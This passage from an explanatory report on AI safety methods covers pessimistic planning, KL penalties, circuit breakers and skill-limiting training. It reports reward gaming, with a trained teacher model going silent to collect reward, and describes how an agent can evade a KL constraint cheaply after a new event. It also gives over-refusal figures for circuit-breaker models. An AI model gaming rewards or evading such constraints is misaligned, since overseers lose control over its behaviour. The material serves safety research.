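| Reach round it, coffee after 5 steps | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary planner reaches across the corner, while the pessimistic one goes around it. If there were no known route to the kettle, the pessimistic planner would stay still.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a plan's value in the pessimistic model exceeds its real value by at most a small margin, which depends on how accurate the model is for known pairs. A plan that looks good in the pessimistic model should therefore be good in reality. On simulated walking, running and hopping robots, MOReL had the best average score in 12 of 20 tests. Without the pessimism, the robots did well at first, but in several tasks their performance collapsed after a few hundred rounds of optimization, probably because the planner had begun to exploit the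 model's errors.

MOReL is good at keeping an agent out of unknown conditions, but it is less useful when the agent's surroundings change. HALT exists only in the model used for planning. If someone puts a vase on the worktop after training, the finished policy will still produce a movement. The robot could instead run the planner and the detector while it works. But if the vase makes the whole scene unknown, every action leads to HALT, including staying still, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. The designers would have to specify that staying still is safe.

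The method also assumes that the reward is known, so its pessimism covers uncertainty about what will happen but not about whether the outcome is undesirable. If a robot had plenty of data on toppling vases but its reward ignored them, the method would treat knocking one over as predictable and would not discourage it.

### Later work on pessimism

MOPO, another algorithm from 2020, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead of cutting the plan off, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. A large enough predicted reward can outweigh this penalty, so a MOPO planner may still enter unfamiliar states. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), imagined runs end when they reach states where the model is unreliable, which is equivalent to entering a HALT state worth 0. This deters an agent only if it expects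 to earn more than 0 by continuing. A robot that loses a little reward for every second of effort might get a higher total by entering those states and ending the run early.

Researchers have also questioned why these penalties help. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with the true rules of the environment, which left the planner no errors to exploit and reduced the penalties to zero. The agents failed completely on most tasks, although removing the model's errors should have improved their performance. The penalties must therefore have been doing something besides guarding against a faulty model.

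*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation. Most such agents simulate only a few steps ahead and then rely on an estimate of all later reward. That estimate tends to be too high where data are scarce. Adding a penalty or simulating much further ahead hides this problem.

Ni and colleagues argue that pessimism can also reduce an agent's reward. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two levers 100 times. Its records cover only the first lever, which gives a reward half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always pulls the first lever, even if the second gives a reward every time. Their own agent, which has no such penalty, tries the second lever briefly and then keeps to the better one.

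In standard tests, their method averaged 80.1 across one group of 12 tasks, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. Their method was among the best on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 datasets of fairly good behaviour in a narrow range of situations.

These tests measure reward, and an agent that tries an unknown lever loses at most a few payouts. But trying an unknown movement beside a vase can do permanent damage, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The case against pessimism is strong where mistakes do little harm and the records are poor, but much weaker in the situations this caution is meant for.

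### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to limit an agent is to penalise it for departing from a *base policy*, a reference policy usually learned by imitating people. The agent can improve on the base policy, but not by behaving in a completely different way.

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random among the better actions of the base policy instead of always taking the best one. With a setting of 10%, it ranks the base policy's actions by expected reward and picks from the top tenth, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy would break a vase in one movement out of 10,000, the quantilizer will break it in at most one out of 1,000, however high the proxy reward for breaking it.

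Developers of language models more often use *KL divergence*. If π(*a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, and β(*a*) is the probability under the base policy, then

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*) / β(*a*))

Divergence is measured in *nats*. An agent that always takes an action with a probability of 1/10,000 under the base policy has a divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. If the action has a probability of zero under the base policy, the divergence is infinite. Developers either subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward or cap the divergence at a fixed number of nats.

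Limiting an agent's KL divergence from a base policy is a sound safeguard if the base policy itself never does anything terrible. But the base policy is normally a learned imitation of the people the developers trust, and *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference between the imitation and the people matters a great deal. Suppose a person never sweeps a vase aside, and a careful imitator gives that action a probability of 1/1,000 because it cannot rule the action out. The imitator is an excellent predictor of the person, but an agent that always sweeps the vase aside has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator, while its divergence from the person is infinite.

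### Why a new event loosens the constraint

Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider an ideal *Bayesian* imitator, which averages the predictions of all computable hypotheses about how the person behaves, giving more weight to those that have predicted better so far. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more.

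For any hypothesis about the person and any event *E* that has never happened, such as the first vase on the worktop, there is a variant hypothesis in which the person behaves the same way until *E* and then acts to maximise the agent's reward. The variant's program is Δ bits longer, because it also needs a description of *E*, a description of the reward, code for finding a high-scoring plan, and a number that sets how high the plan should score. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the original. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until *E* happens, so no data gathered before then can change the ratio of their weights.

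Once *E* happens, the agent can follow the reward-maximising plan. The imitator assigns each action sequence at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the plan assigns it, so the total divergence is at most about Δ bits, however long the agent continues. The theorem holds for any reward, any new event and any score below the best possible.

If the imitator gives the maximising hypothesis a weight of 1/1,000, the agent uses at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, nats over the whole future by following the plan. The table shows how the agent uses them if the imitator's other hypotheses give each of the plan's actions a probability of 10%.

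| Step after the new event | Weight on "the person is now maximising reward" | Probability that the imitator gives the next action | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 2.29 |
| 2 | 1% | 11% | 2.22 |
| 3 | 9% | 18% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 50% | 55% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 91% | 92% | 0.09 |
| 6 | 99% | 99% | 0.01 |

Each action that fits the plan raises the probability the imitator assigns to the person behaving this way. After six steps, almost all of the 6.9 nats of divergence has accumulated, and the agent can continue the plan while adding very little more. Over 1,000 steps, the divergence averages 0.007 nats a step, which would look harmless to anyone who checked it step by step.

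More training data barely helps. An event that is already in the data is no longer new, but other simple, new events will still happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

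The theorem describes an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and it assumes an agent capable of finding the high-scoring plan. A real Δ might also be far more than the ten bits in this example. Even so, the theorem reveals a weakness in the basic idea, which is that the constraint is loosest just after something new happens, because the imitator's predictions of what the person would do are least certain then. A proxy goal is also most likely to diverge from the intended one at that point.

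Changing the measure of distance does not solve the problem. With total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B, which is now several generations old. One copy played a student, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the teacher earned more reward for higher scores. The original model, without this training, also served as the base policy. The teacher had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for an entire conversation of 256 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model produces.

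With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and because an empty reply counted as neutral, this reliably earned half of the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget at the start of the conversation and then needed almost none to continue the silence. It also switched from double to single line spacing so that more empty replies would fit. With 10 nats, it managed this only some of the time.

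A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you". The trained teacher therefore probably differed more from real people than from the model that imitated them.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average divergence per token was lower, but empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with a 10-nat budget and more frequent with a 20-nat budget. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

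The experiment covers only seven training runs, one of which the team discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also supports only part of the theory. The proof requires a behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The result shows that a trained agent can find a simple habit that the imitator failed to rule out and switch to it for a small, one-off penalty. The silence is a competent failure, though it might look like abstention, because the teacher went quiet when silence earned reward.

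### A pessimistic imitator and its price

The proposed repair is a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, instead of averaging the hypotheses. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

Suppose the imitator has three hypotheses about what a person does on meeting a vase.

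| | Weight | Reach round | Stop | Sweep aside | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident person | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Hesitant person | 39.9% | 20% | 80% | 0% | – |
| Reward maximiser | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| **Ordinary imitator** | | 62% | 38% | 0.1% | 0% |
| **Pessimistic, first two hypotheses** | | 20% | 10% | 0% | 70% |
| **Pessimistic, all three** | | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

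Sweeping the vase aside now has a probability of exactly zero, so no finite budget of nats allows it. If the hypothesis that correctly describes the person is among the imitator's plausible hypotheses, the imitator's probability for any action is never higher than the person's own. An agent within a given budget of the imitator is then guaranteed to be within that budget of the person.

The last two rows show the drawback. To be confident of keeping the true hypothesis, the designers have to keep unlikely ones too, and each one they keep can only increase the number of requests for help. The agent does ask less often as it gains experience. An earlier theorem shows that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all future steps, is finite. This is a weak limit, since it would still allow the agent to ask on about 1% of steps after a million steps.

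Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might leave out the hypothesis that matters. They also accept that an agent tied to human behaviour may never reach the highest performance. Like the mentor-based methods of Plaut and colleagues, the approach needs somebody available to answer the agent's requests for help.

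### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues instead propose using uncertainty to block actions. Their *Scientist AI*, the exception in Dung and Mai's analysis, would have no goals in the world. It would form theories to explain its observations, and estimate the probability that a statement is true using all the theories that fit them. One proposed use is as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action if it estimates that the probability of harm is too high.

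Suppose two theories fit everything the system has seen of the coffee robot's owner. One, with a weight of 80%, implies that the owner does not care about vases, and the other, with 20%, implies that the owner treasures them. A system that acted on the most likely theory would let the robot sweep the vase aside. The guardrail would estimate a 20% chance of harm and block the movement because that exceeds its 1% tolerance.

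The guardrail also uses a Bayesian average, but here doubt about whether an action is safe counts against it. An unlikely hypothesis that the action is harmless can barely lower the estimated risk, whereas under a KL penalty, an unlikely hypothesis that permits the action keeps the penalty low enough for the agent to take it.

A guardrail still has weaknesses. An agent that searches through enough plans may find one whose danger the guardrail underestimates, which is the problem Christiano described. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues describe a research plan rather than a finished system, and they expect its estimates to improve with more computing power. The estimates would need to be accurate in unfamiliar conditions, where there is the least evidence to check them against.

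### What each approach takes for granted

These methods place the burden of safety on different things.

| Approach | What has to be right | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex architecture | The list of harms, and the set of states from which the backup can recover | The backup takes over too late, or never |
| Pessimistic planning | The measure of what the agent does not know | The agent plans confidently through the unknown |
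| Quantilizer or KL penalty | The base policy's behaviour in new situations | The agent adopts harmful behaviour at little cost |

The simplex architecture applies to narrow physical tasks with a known safe state. There it seems the most dependable of the three, because engineers can verify the backup and test the switch on a real machine. It doesn't change either of the earlier distances, *S* or *G*, since the learned controller keeps its skill and may well have the wrong goal. It only disconnects the controller from the motors when harm is near.

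Pessimistic planning comes closest to making *S* smaller than *G*, because the agent gives up on plans that reach the edge of its data. But it locates that edge by where its models start to disagree, so if all four misclassify a vase as a mug, the agent will continue with its plan.

A base policy can keep an agent's behaviour sensible in situations that resemble the recorded ones, which the other two methods are not designed to do. It is weakest when the people it imitates never faced the choice the agent now faces. For example, a base policy trained on recordings of people playing CoinRun with the coin always on the right would run right, and an agent kept close to that policy would do the same even when the coin was elsewhere.

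Designers could combine these methods, but a pessimistic planner and a pessimistic imitator built from ensembles could both miss a vase for the same reason. A brake that engages when the arm meets unexpected resistance does not need to recognise the vase, but it engages only after the arm has touched it.

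## Training skills that stop at a boundary

A backup controller or a conservative policy limits what an agent does with its skill. Designers could instead limit the skill itself by training the agent to be competent only within an approved range of conditions. The coffee robot would then handle mugs well on worktops like those in its training, but lose the ability to reach for anything when a vase appeared. The designers would have deliberately set *S*, the distance at which skill fails.

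Researchers developed most existing methods for other reasons, such as stopping customers from using a company's model on unlicensed data. The results still show how precisely training can limit a skill and what drawbacks the limit has.

### Non-transferable learning

Most research on generalisation tries to extend a network's skill to new kinds of data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, tried to prevent this. Their method trains an image classifier on an approved set of pictures and an off-limits set at the same time. In its simplest form, training minimises

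*L* = *L*in − min(1, 0.1 × *L*out)

where *L*in is the average loss on approved pictures and *L*out the average loss on off-limits ones. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the network gets approved pictures right and off-limits pictures wrong. An off-limits loss of 2 lowers the total by 0.2, and a loss of 10 lowers it by 1. A loss above 10 brings no further benefit. Without that cap, the off-limits pictures could dominate training and ruin performance on the approved ones.

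Training could satisfy this formula by changing little more than the network's last layer, and a little retraining would then restore the skill. The full version therefore multiplies *L*out by a measure of how much the network's internal features differ between the two sets.

If designers know which data they want to exclude, they can use those data as the off-limits set. If they don't, a "source-only" version generates the set for them. A generative network learns to imitate the approved pictures, then produces altered ones at five distances from the originals and in four directions. The classifier learns to fail on all the altered pictures. Of these methods, this one comes closest to a boundary that excludes everything unapproved, because designers only have to supply examples of what they approve.

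Wang and colleagues tested the source-only version on five collections of digits. They trained each network on one collection and measured its accuracy on the other four. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The averages below come from their results for each pair of collections.

| Approved collection | Accuracy inside, ordinary → restricted | Average accuracy outside, ordinary → restricted | Highest accuracy outside, restricted |
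|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.9% → 98.9% | 53.2% → 14.8% | 20.8% |
| Digits from envelopes | 99.8% → 98.9% | 45.1% → 7.9% | 10.1% |
| House numbers | 89.5% → 88.0% | 52.7% → 11.3% | 12.7% |
| MNIST digits on varied backgrounds | 91.3% → 89.1% | 67.6% → 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Computer-generated digits | 97.2% → 96.9% | 52.0% → 20.2% | 39.2% |

The restriction lowered accuracy inside the boundary by at most 2.2 percentage points, and accuracy outside usually fell close to chance. The main exception was the network trained on computer-generated digits, which still classified 39.2% of the MNIST digits correctly. The altered pictures in its training apparently did not cover plain handwriting well.

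In another version, every approved picture carries a faint added pattern, and the network learns to fail on pictures without it. The highest accuracy on unapproved pictures was 42.7%, for a collection that carried the pattern but was new to the network. A coffee robot could be trained to work only when it receives a similar signal, but something would first have to decide whether the scene was suitable.

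The method does less well on images that are harder to classify than digits. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) compared five methods on nine groups of datasets, with the off-limits data known in advance. Ordinary networks averaged 83.0% accuracy on approved data, while restricted ones averaged between 69.6% and 79.0%.

The original method failed in opposite ways on the two hardest groups. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles, it kept accuracy on approved pictures at 64.8%, but accuracy on off-limits pictures fell only from 36.9% to 32.4%. On DomainNet, which has six styles, accuracy fell from 9.9% to 1.4% on off-limits pictures, but also from 45.6% to 7.6% on approved ones.

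According to earlier work reviewed by Hong and colleagues, two of the methods also lose a lot of accuracy on slightly altered versions of approved pictures. A robot with this problem might stop working when the light changes. In their own tests, Hong and colleagues also found that the restriction is fragile in all five methods.

### Lost skill and reversed skill

Training a network to be wrong is different from removing its skill. Suppose a classifier has only two labels, mug and bowl, and it labels every mug a bowl and every bowl a mug. Its accuracy is zero, but anyone can recover the right answers by swapping the labels.

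This matters much more for agents. If designers trained a CoinRun agent to earn as little reward as possible outside the boundary, it might learn to recognise coins and skilfully avoid them. That would be a competent failure, much like that of the agent that followed the anti-expert.

The methods that Hong and colleagues review replace the goal of being as wrong as possible with several alternatives. One trains the network to give the label after the correct one, so it labels a 3 as a 4. This preserves the whole skill in a disguised form. Another trains it to give every label the same probability, which carries no information about the picture. For image generators, the same method trains the network to produce a blank output.

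For a robot, the nearest equivalent to a blank output is to stop. If it chose every movement with equal probability, it would also lose its skill, but its arm would keep swinging around beside the vase.

### Circuit breakers

*Circuit breakers* respond to what a language model is starting to write, whatever the situation it is in. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from the observation that a model's internal states differ when it produces harmful text. Each state is a long list of numbers. The researchers train a copy of the model on examples of harmful and ordinary text, and compare its states with the original's:

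rerouting loss = max(0, cosine of the angle between old and new states), on harmful text

retain loss = distance between old and new states, on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 if two states point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the old state is (3, 4). Moving it to (4, −3) gives a cosine of 0, so the rerouting loss is 0. Moving it to (−3, −4) gives a cosine of −1, but the loss is still 0. The loss therefore doesn't reward pushing the state all the way to its opposite, which would hold the same information with the signs reversed.

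When the trained model begins a harmful answer, its internal states shift to ones that later layers cannot use to continue the answer, and the output turns into nonsense or a refusal. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one chip. The first row below averages ten tests, most of which included attempts to bypass the model's safety training.

| | Mistral 7B, before → after | Llama 3 8B, before → after |
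|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |
| Score on general tests | 65.4 → 65.4 | 68.8 → 68.3 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 2.0% → 3.4% | 2.2% → 6.2% |

The general scores hardly changed, but Llama refused nearly three times as many ordinary requests. In a separate test with 100 requests for harmful actions through software tools, circuit breakers cut compliance by more than 80%. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found that the original tests may have overestimated the method's robustness.

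How far the protection extends depends on the training examples. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted requests in its own category well, but its resistance to requests in the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to its own. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities gave broader protection than training on cybercrime.

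They also tried leaving the model's internal states unchanged and training a small probe to detect harmful ones and stop the model. Across five tests, Llama answered 6.8% of harmful requests with the better of two probes and 3.1% with circuit breakers, at the same rate of mistaken refusals. The attacks did not target the probe directly, so this comparison probably favours it. For an agent that controls machinery, though, a nonsensical command can still move a motor, so a clean stop could be worth a somewhat higher miss rate.

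### Models that resist retraining for harm

Other methods take effect when someone tries to change the model. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, possibly for a purpose its developers wanted to prevent. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) aimed to make a model no more useful for one chosen harmful task than a network with random weights.

Their training procedure repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for that task, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated fine-tuning works badly, while preserving performance on a permitted task. It also guards against the reversed labels described above by letting the simulated user correct the model's outputs.

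Researchers trained a very small language model to be slow to learn a blocked task during later fine-tuning, while still learning a permitted one well. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession from their professional biography, and the blocked task was to identify their gender after the researchers had replaced the pronouns. The model learned to identify gender about as slowly as a random network, and it still learned professions well. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during training was enough to produce this result, although the real fine-tuning attempts ran for up to 1,000 steps.

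Despite the name, the model keeps its general abilities. It only fails to give a user a head start on a task that the developers specified in advance.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, went further and tied general ability to the harmful training itself. During training, a *gradient* shows how the loss would change with each of the model's weights, and each step moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let *g*harm be the gradient for harmful examples and *g*ord the gradient for ordinary ones. A small step of size η that reduces the harmful loss changes the ordinary loss by about

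−η × |*g*harm| × |*g*ord| × cosine of the angle between them

If both gradients have a length of 1 and η is 0.1, a training step on the harmful material lowers the ordinary loss by 0.05 when the cosine is 0.5 and raises it by 0.05 when the cosine is −0.5. Wang and colleagues train the model to make this cosine negative, so that learning the harmful material damages everything else. They also train it to refuse harmful requests, and make the harmful material harder to learn so that anyone retraining the model has to take more of these damaging steps.

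In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was prepared using seven categories of harmful material and then fine-tuned on seven others. Each cell below gives a harmfulness score, followed by the average score on four general tests.

| Harmful fine-tuning | Ordinary model | Self-destructive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 / 51.6 | 3.8 / 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 / 51.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| Moderate | 79.2 / 49.1 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
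| Strongest | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

This is the clearest example of a model that loses its general competence in response to a trigger, and the trigger also worked for categories the researchers had left out. In ordinary use, the prepared model lost less than one point on the general tests and could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. It refused fewer safe requests than the ordinary model.

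The collapse depends on the proportion of harmful data in fine-tuning. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the model's general score stayed at 50.8, and its harmfulness score was 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the ordinary model. The protection therefore worked without a collapse. Wang and colleagues have not tested the method on very large models.

### Narrow training

A simpler idea is to give a model only the skills its job requires. A robot that has learned only to make coffee might seem unlikely to do anything else competently.

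Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that training a network only on a narrow skill can fail to teach it. Their networks had to decide whether the number of 1s among chosen digits in a binary string was odd or even. Each easy task used one of four groups of four digits, and the hard task used all four groups together. Of 40 networks trained on both the easy and hard tasks, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained on the hard task alone learned it within two billion examples. The networks apparently needed the easy skills as building blocks.

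Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived, and that many useful systems learn from narrow data. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to read much text. But where a skill depends on broader training, designers have to start with a broadly trained model and remove what they don't want.

Removing one skill while keeping another is difficult because networks often spread a skill over many components and use the same components for several skills. In one study that pruned networks to keep one hard task, brief retraining could often restore some performance on another. The overlap between tasks varied greatly with the random seed. Extra training that pushed unneeded weights towards zero separated the tasks better, and retraining then no longer restored the unwanted one.

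The team also pruned Llama 3.2 1B to specialise in Python code. After some further training, removing components at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests the model has no neat set of Python components, or at least none that their method could find. They did not test whether the pruned model had lost its other skills.

Even a narrow agent can stay competent outside its training distribution. The CoinRun agent had learned only one game, but it still ran and jumped expertly after the coin moved. Narrow training limits how many skills an agent learns, but it does not restrict those skills to the conditions in which the agent learned them.

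### Separating skills during training

Designers may have more success if they choose which part of a network will hold a skill before the network learns it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls which parts of a network each training example can change, so that designers can later delete one of those parts to remove what it learned.

The method can also capture related material that nobody labelled, an effect the researchers call *absorption*. In one language model, they directed learning about the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal state, and that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

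In *Gradient Routing*, an agent also learned to visit two kinds of square, Diamond and Ghost, in a small grid world, using a separate module for each kind. Removing the Ghost module steered the agent towards Diamond squares. The method worked even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the technique and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Text labelled as biology could change only a reserved part of the network. Text labelled as other subjects trained the model with that part switched off, and unlabelled text could change everything. After training, the team set the reserved part to zero.

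At equal performance on other subjects, the model knew less biology than one trained on data with the biology articles filtered out. This required about 6% more computing. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as much training text as it did with a standard method that suppresses knowledge after training. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, all tiny by current standards, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as models grew.

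An agent may lose its ability to stop safely along with its other skills. Separating the skills could help. If one module of the coffee robot handled reaching and pouring and another handled setting down a kettle, designers could switch off the first and keep the second. In the earlier notation, *S* could be small while *H*, the distance at which the robot can no longer reach a safe state, stayed large. But both modules would probably still rely on the same vision, and something would have to decide when to switch off the first module.

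### Shifts that nobody foresaw

Defences tied to harmful material would not protect the vase. The robot's weights do not change when it enters a new kitchen, so a defence against retraining would not activate. A circuit breaker responds to internal states that resemble its examples of harm. If the robot's goal ignores vases, its internal states may be much the same when it sweeps one aside as during any other reach, so the circuit breaker may not activate either. In CoinRun, the agent runs past the coin using the same movements that earned reward in training.

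Non-transferable learning is more relevant because its trigger is the kind of input. But its designers still have to supply or generate examples from outside the boundary, and if they can generate levels with the coin in new places, they could presumably train the agent to fetch it there instead.

Designers can often generate a situation without knowing what the agent should do in it. For example, they could fill simulated kitchens with thousands of random objects and train the robot to stop whenever an object not on its approved list appeared. Some of the objects would be vases, but nobody would need to know the value of *w* for any of them.

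The digit experiments offer some hope that a boundary around known-good conditions could exclude everything else by default, because the restricted networks failed on most collections that the designers had never supplied. But those collections looked different from the approved one, as did the pictures the generative network had produced. A moved coin, by contrast, is a familiar object in a new place. Absorption might extend a boundary to related cases, as it did from California to Oregon, but it is unclear what would connect a moved coin to the cases the designers had thought of. The tendency of networks to revert to a constant answer would not help much either, because a moved coin hardly triggers it.

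A very strict boundary would also make the robot nearly useless. Suppose kitchens differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the kettle is on the left, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible kitchens. If training covered 10,000 of them and the robot stopped in all the others, it would not work in 99% of possible kitchens, most of which would be safe. Designers therefore have to decide which features may vary freely. If they wrongly allow a feature to vary, the robot can keep working in kitchens where it should stop.

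### A proposed CoinRun experiment

An experiment with CoinRun-like agents could test whether a boundary covers a change that its designers left out. The following design is a proposal. All the agents would first learn from levels with the coin at the right-hand wall, and some would also learn to stand still in altered levels:

| Group | Extra training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | None |
| Boundary without moved coins | Stand still in levels with strange objects, colours and layouts, but with the coin always at the wall |
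| Boundary with moved coins | The same, plus some levels with the coin elsewhere |
| Random stopping | None, but the agent freezes at random as often as the agents trained without moved coins |

Researchers would then move the coin away from the wall in small steps. At each distance, they would record how often the agent ran past the coin to the wall and how often it stopped before reaching the wall. They would also measure success in new levels with the coin in its usual place, and in levels with harmless changes such as an unfamiliar background.

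The agents trained without moved coins matter most because they test whether the boundary covers a shift that nobody included in training. It would if these agents stopped before passing the coin much more often than the randomly stopping agents and still did well in ordinary levels. If only the agents trained with moved coins stopped, the method would depend on designers anticipating the shift. The second result seems more likely, because the moved coin had little effect on the detectors that researchers tried in CoinRun.

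Each group would need many agents with different random seeds, since the proxy can vary with the seed. A good test would also train the agents a little more after they stopped using the skill, to see whether they had lost it.

In a harder version, standing still near a monster would be fatal, so the agent would have to retreat to a safe platform before it stopped. Researchers could use gradient routing to put retreating in one module and coin-seeking in another, then switch off the coin-seeking module and see whether the agent still reached the platform. They could repeat the test with a blurred screen, which would affect both modules.
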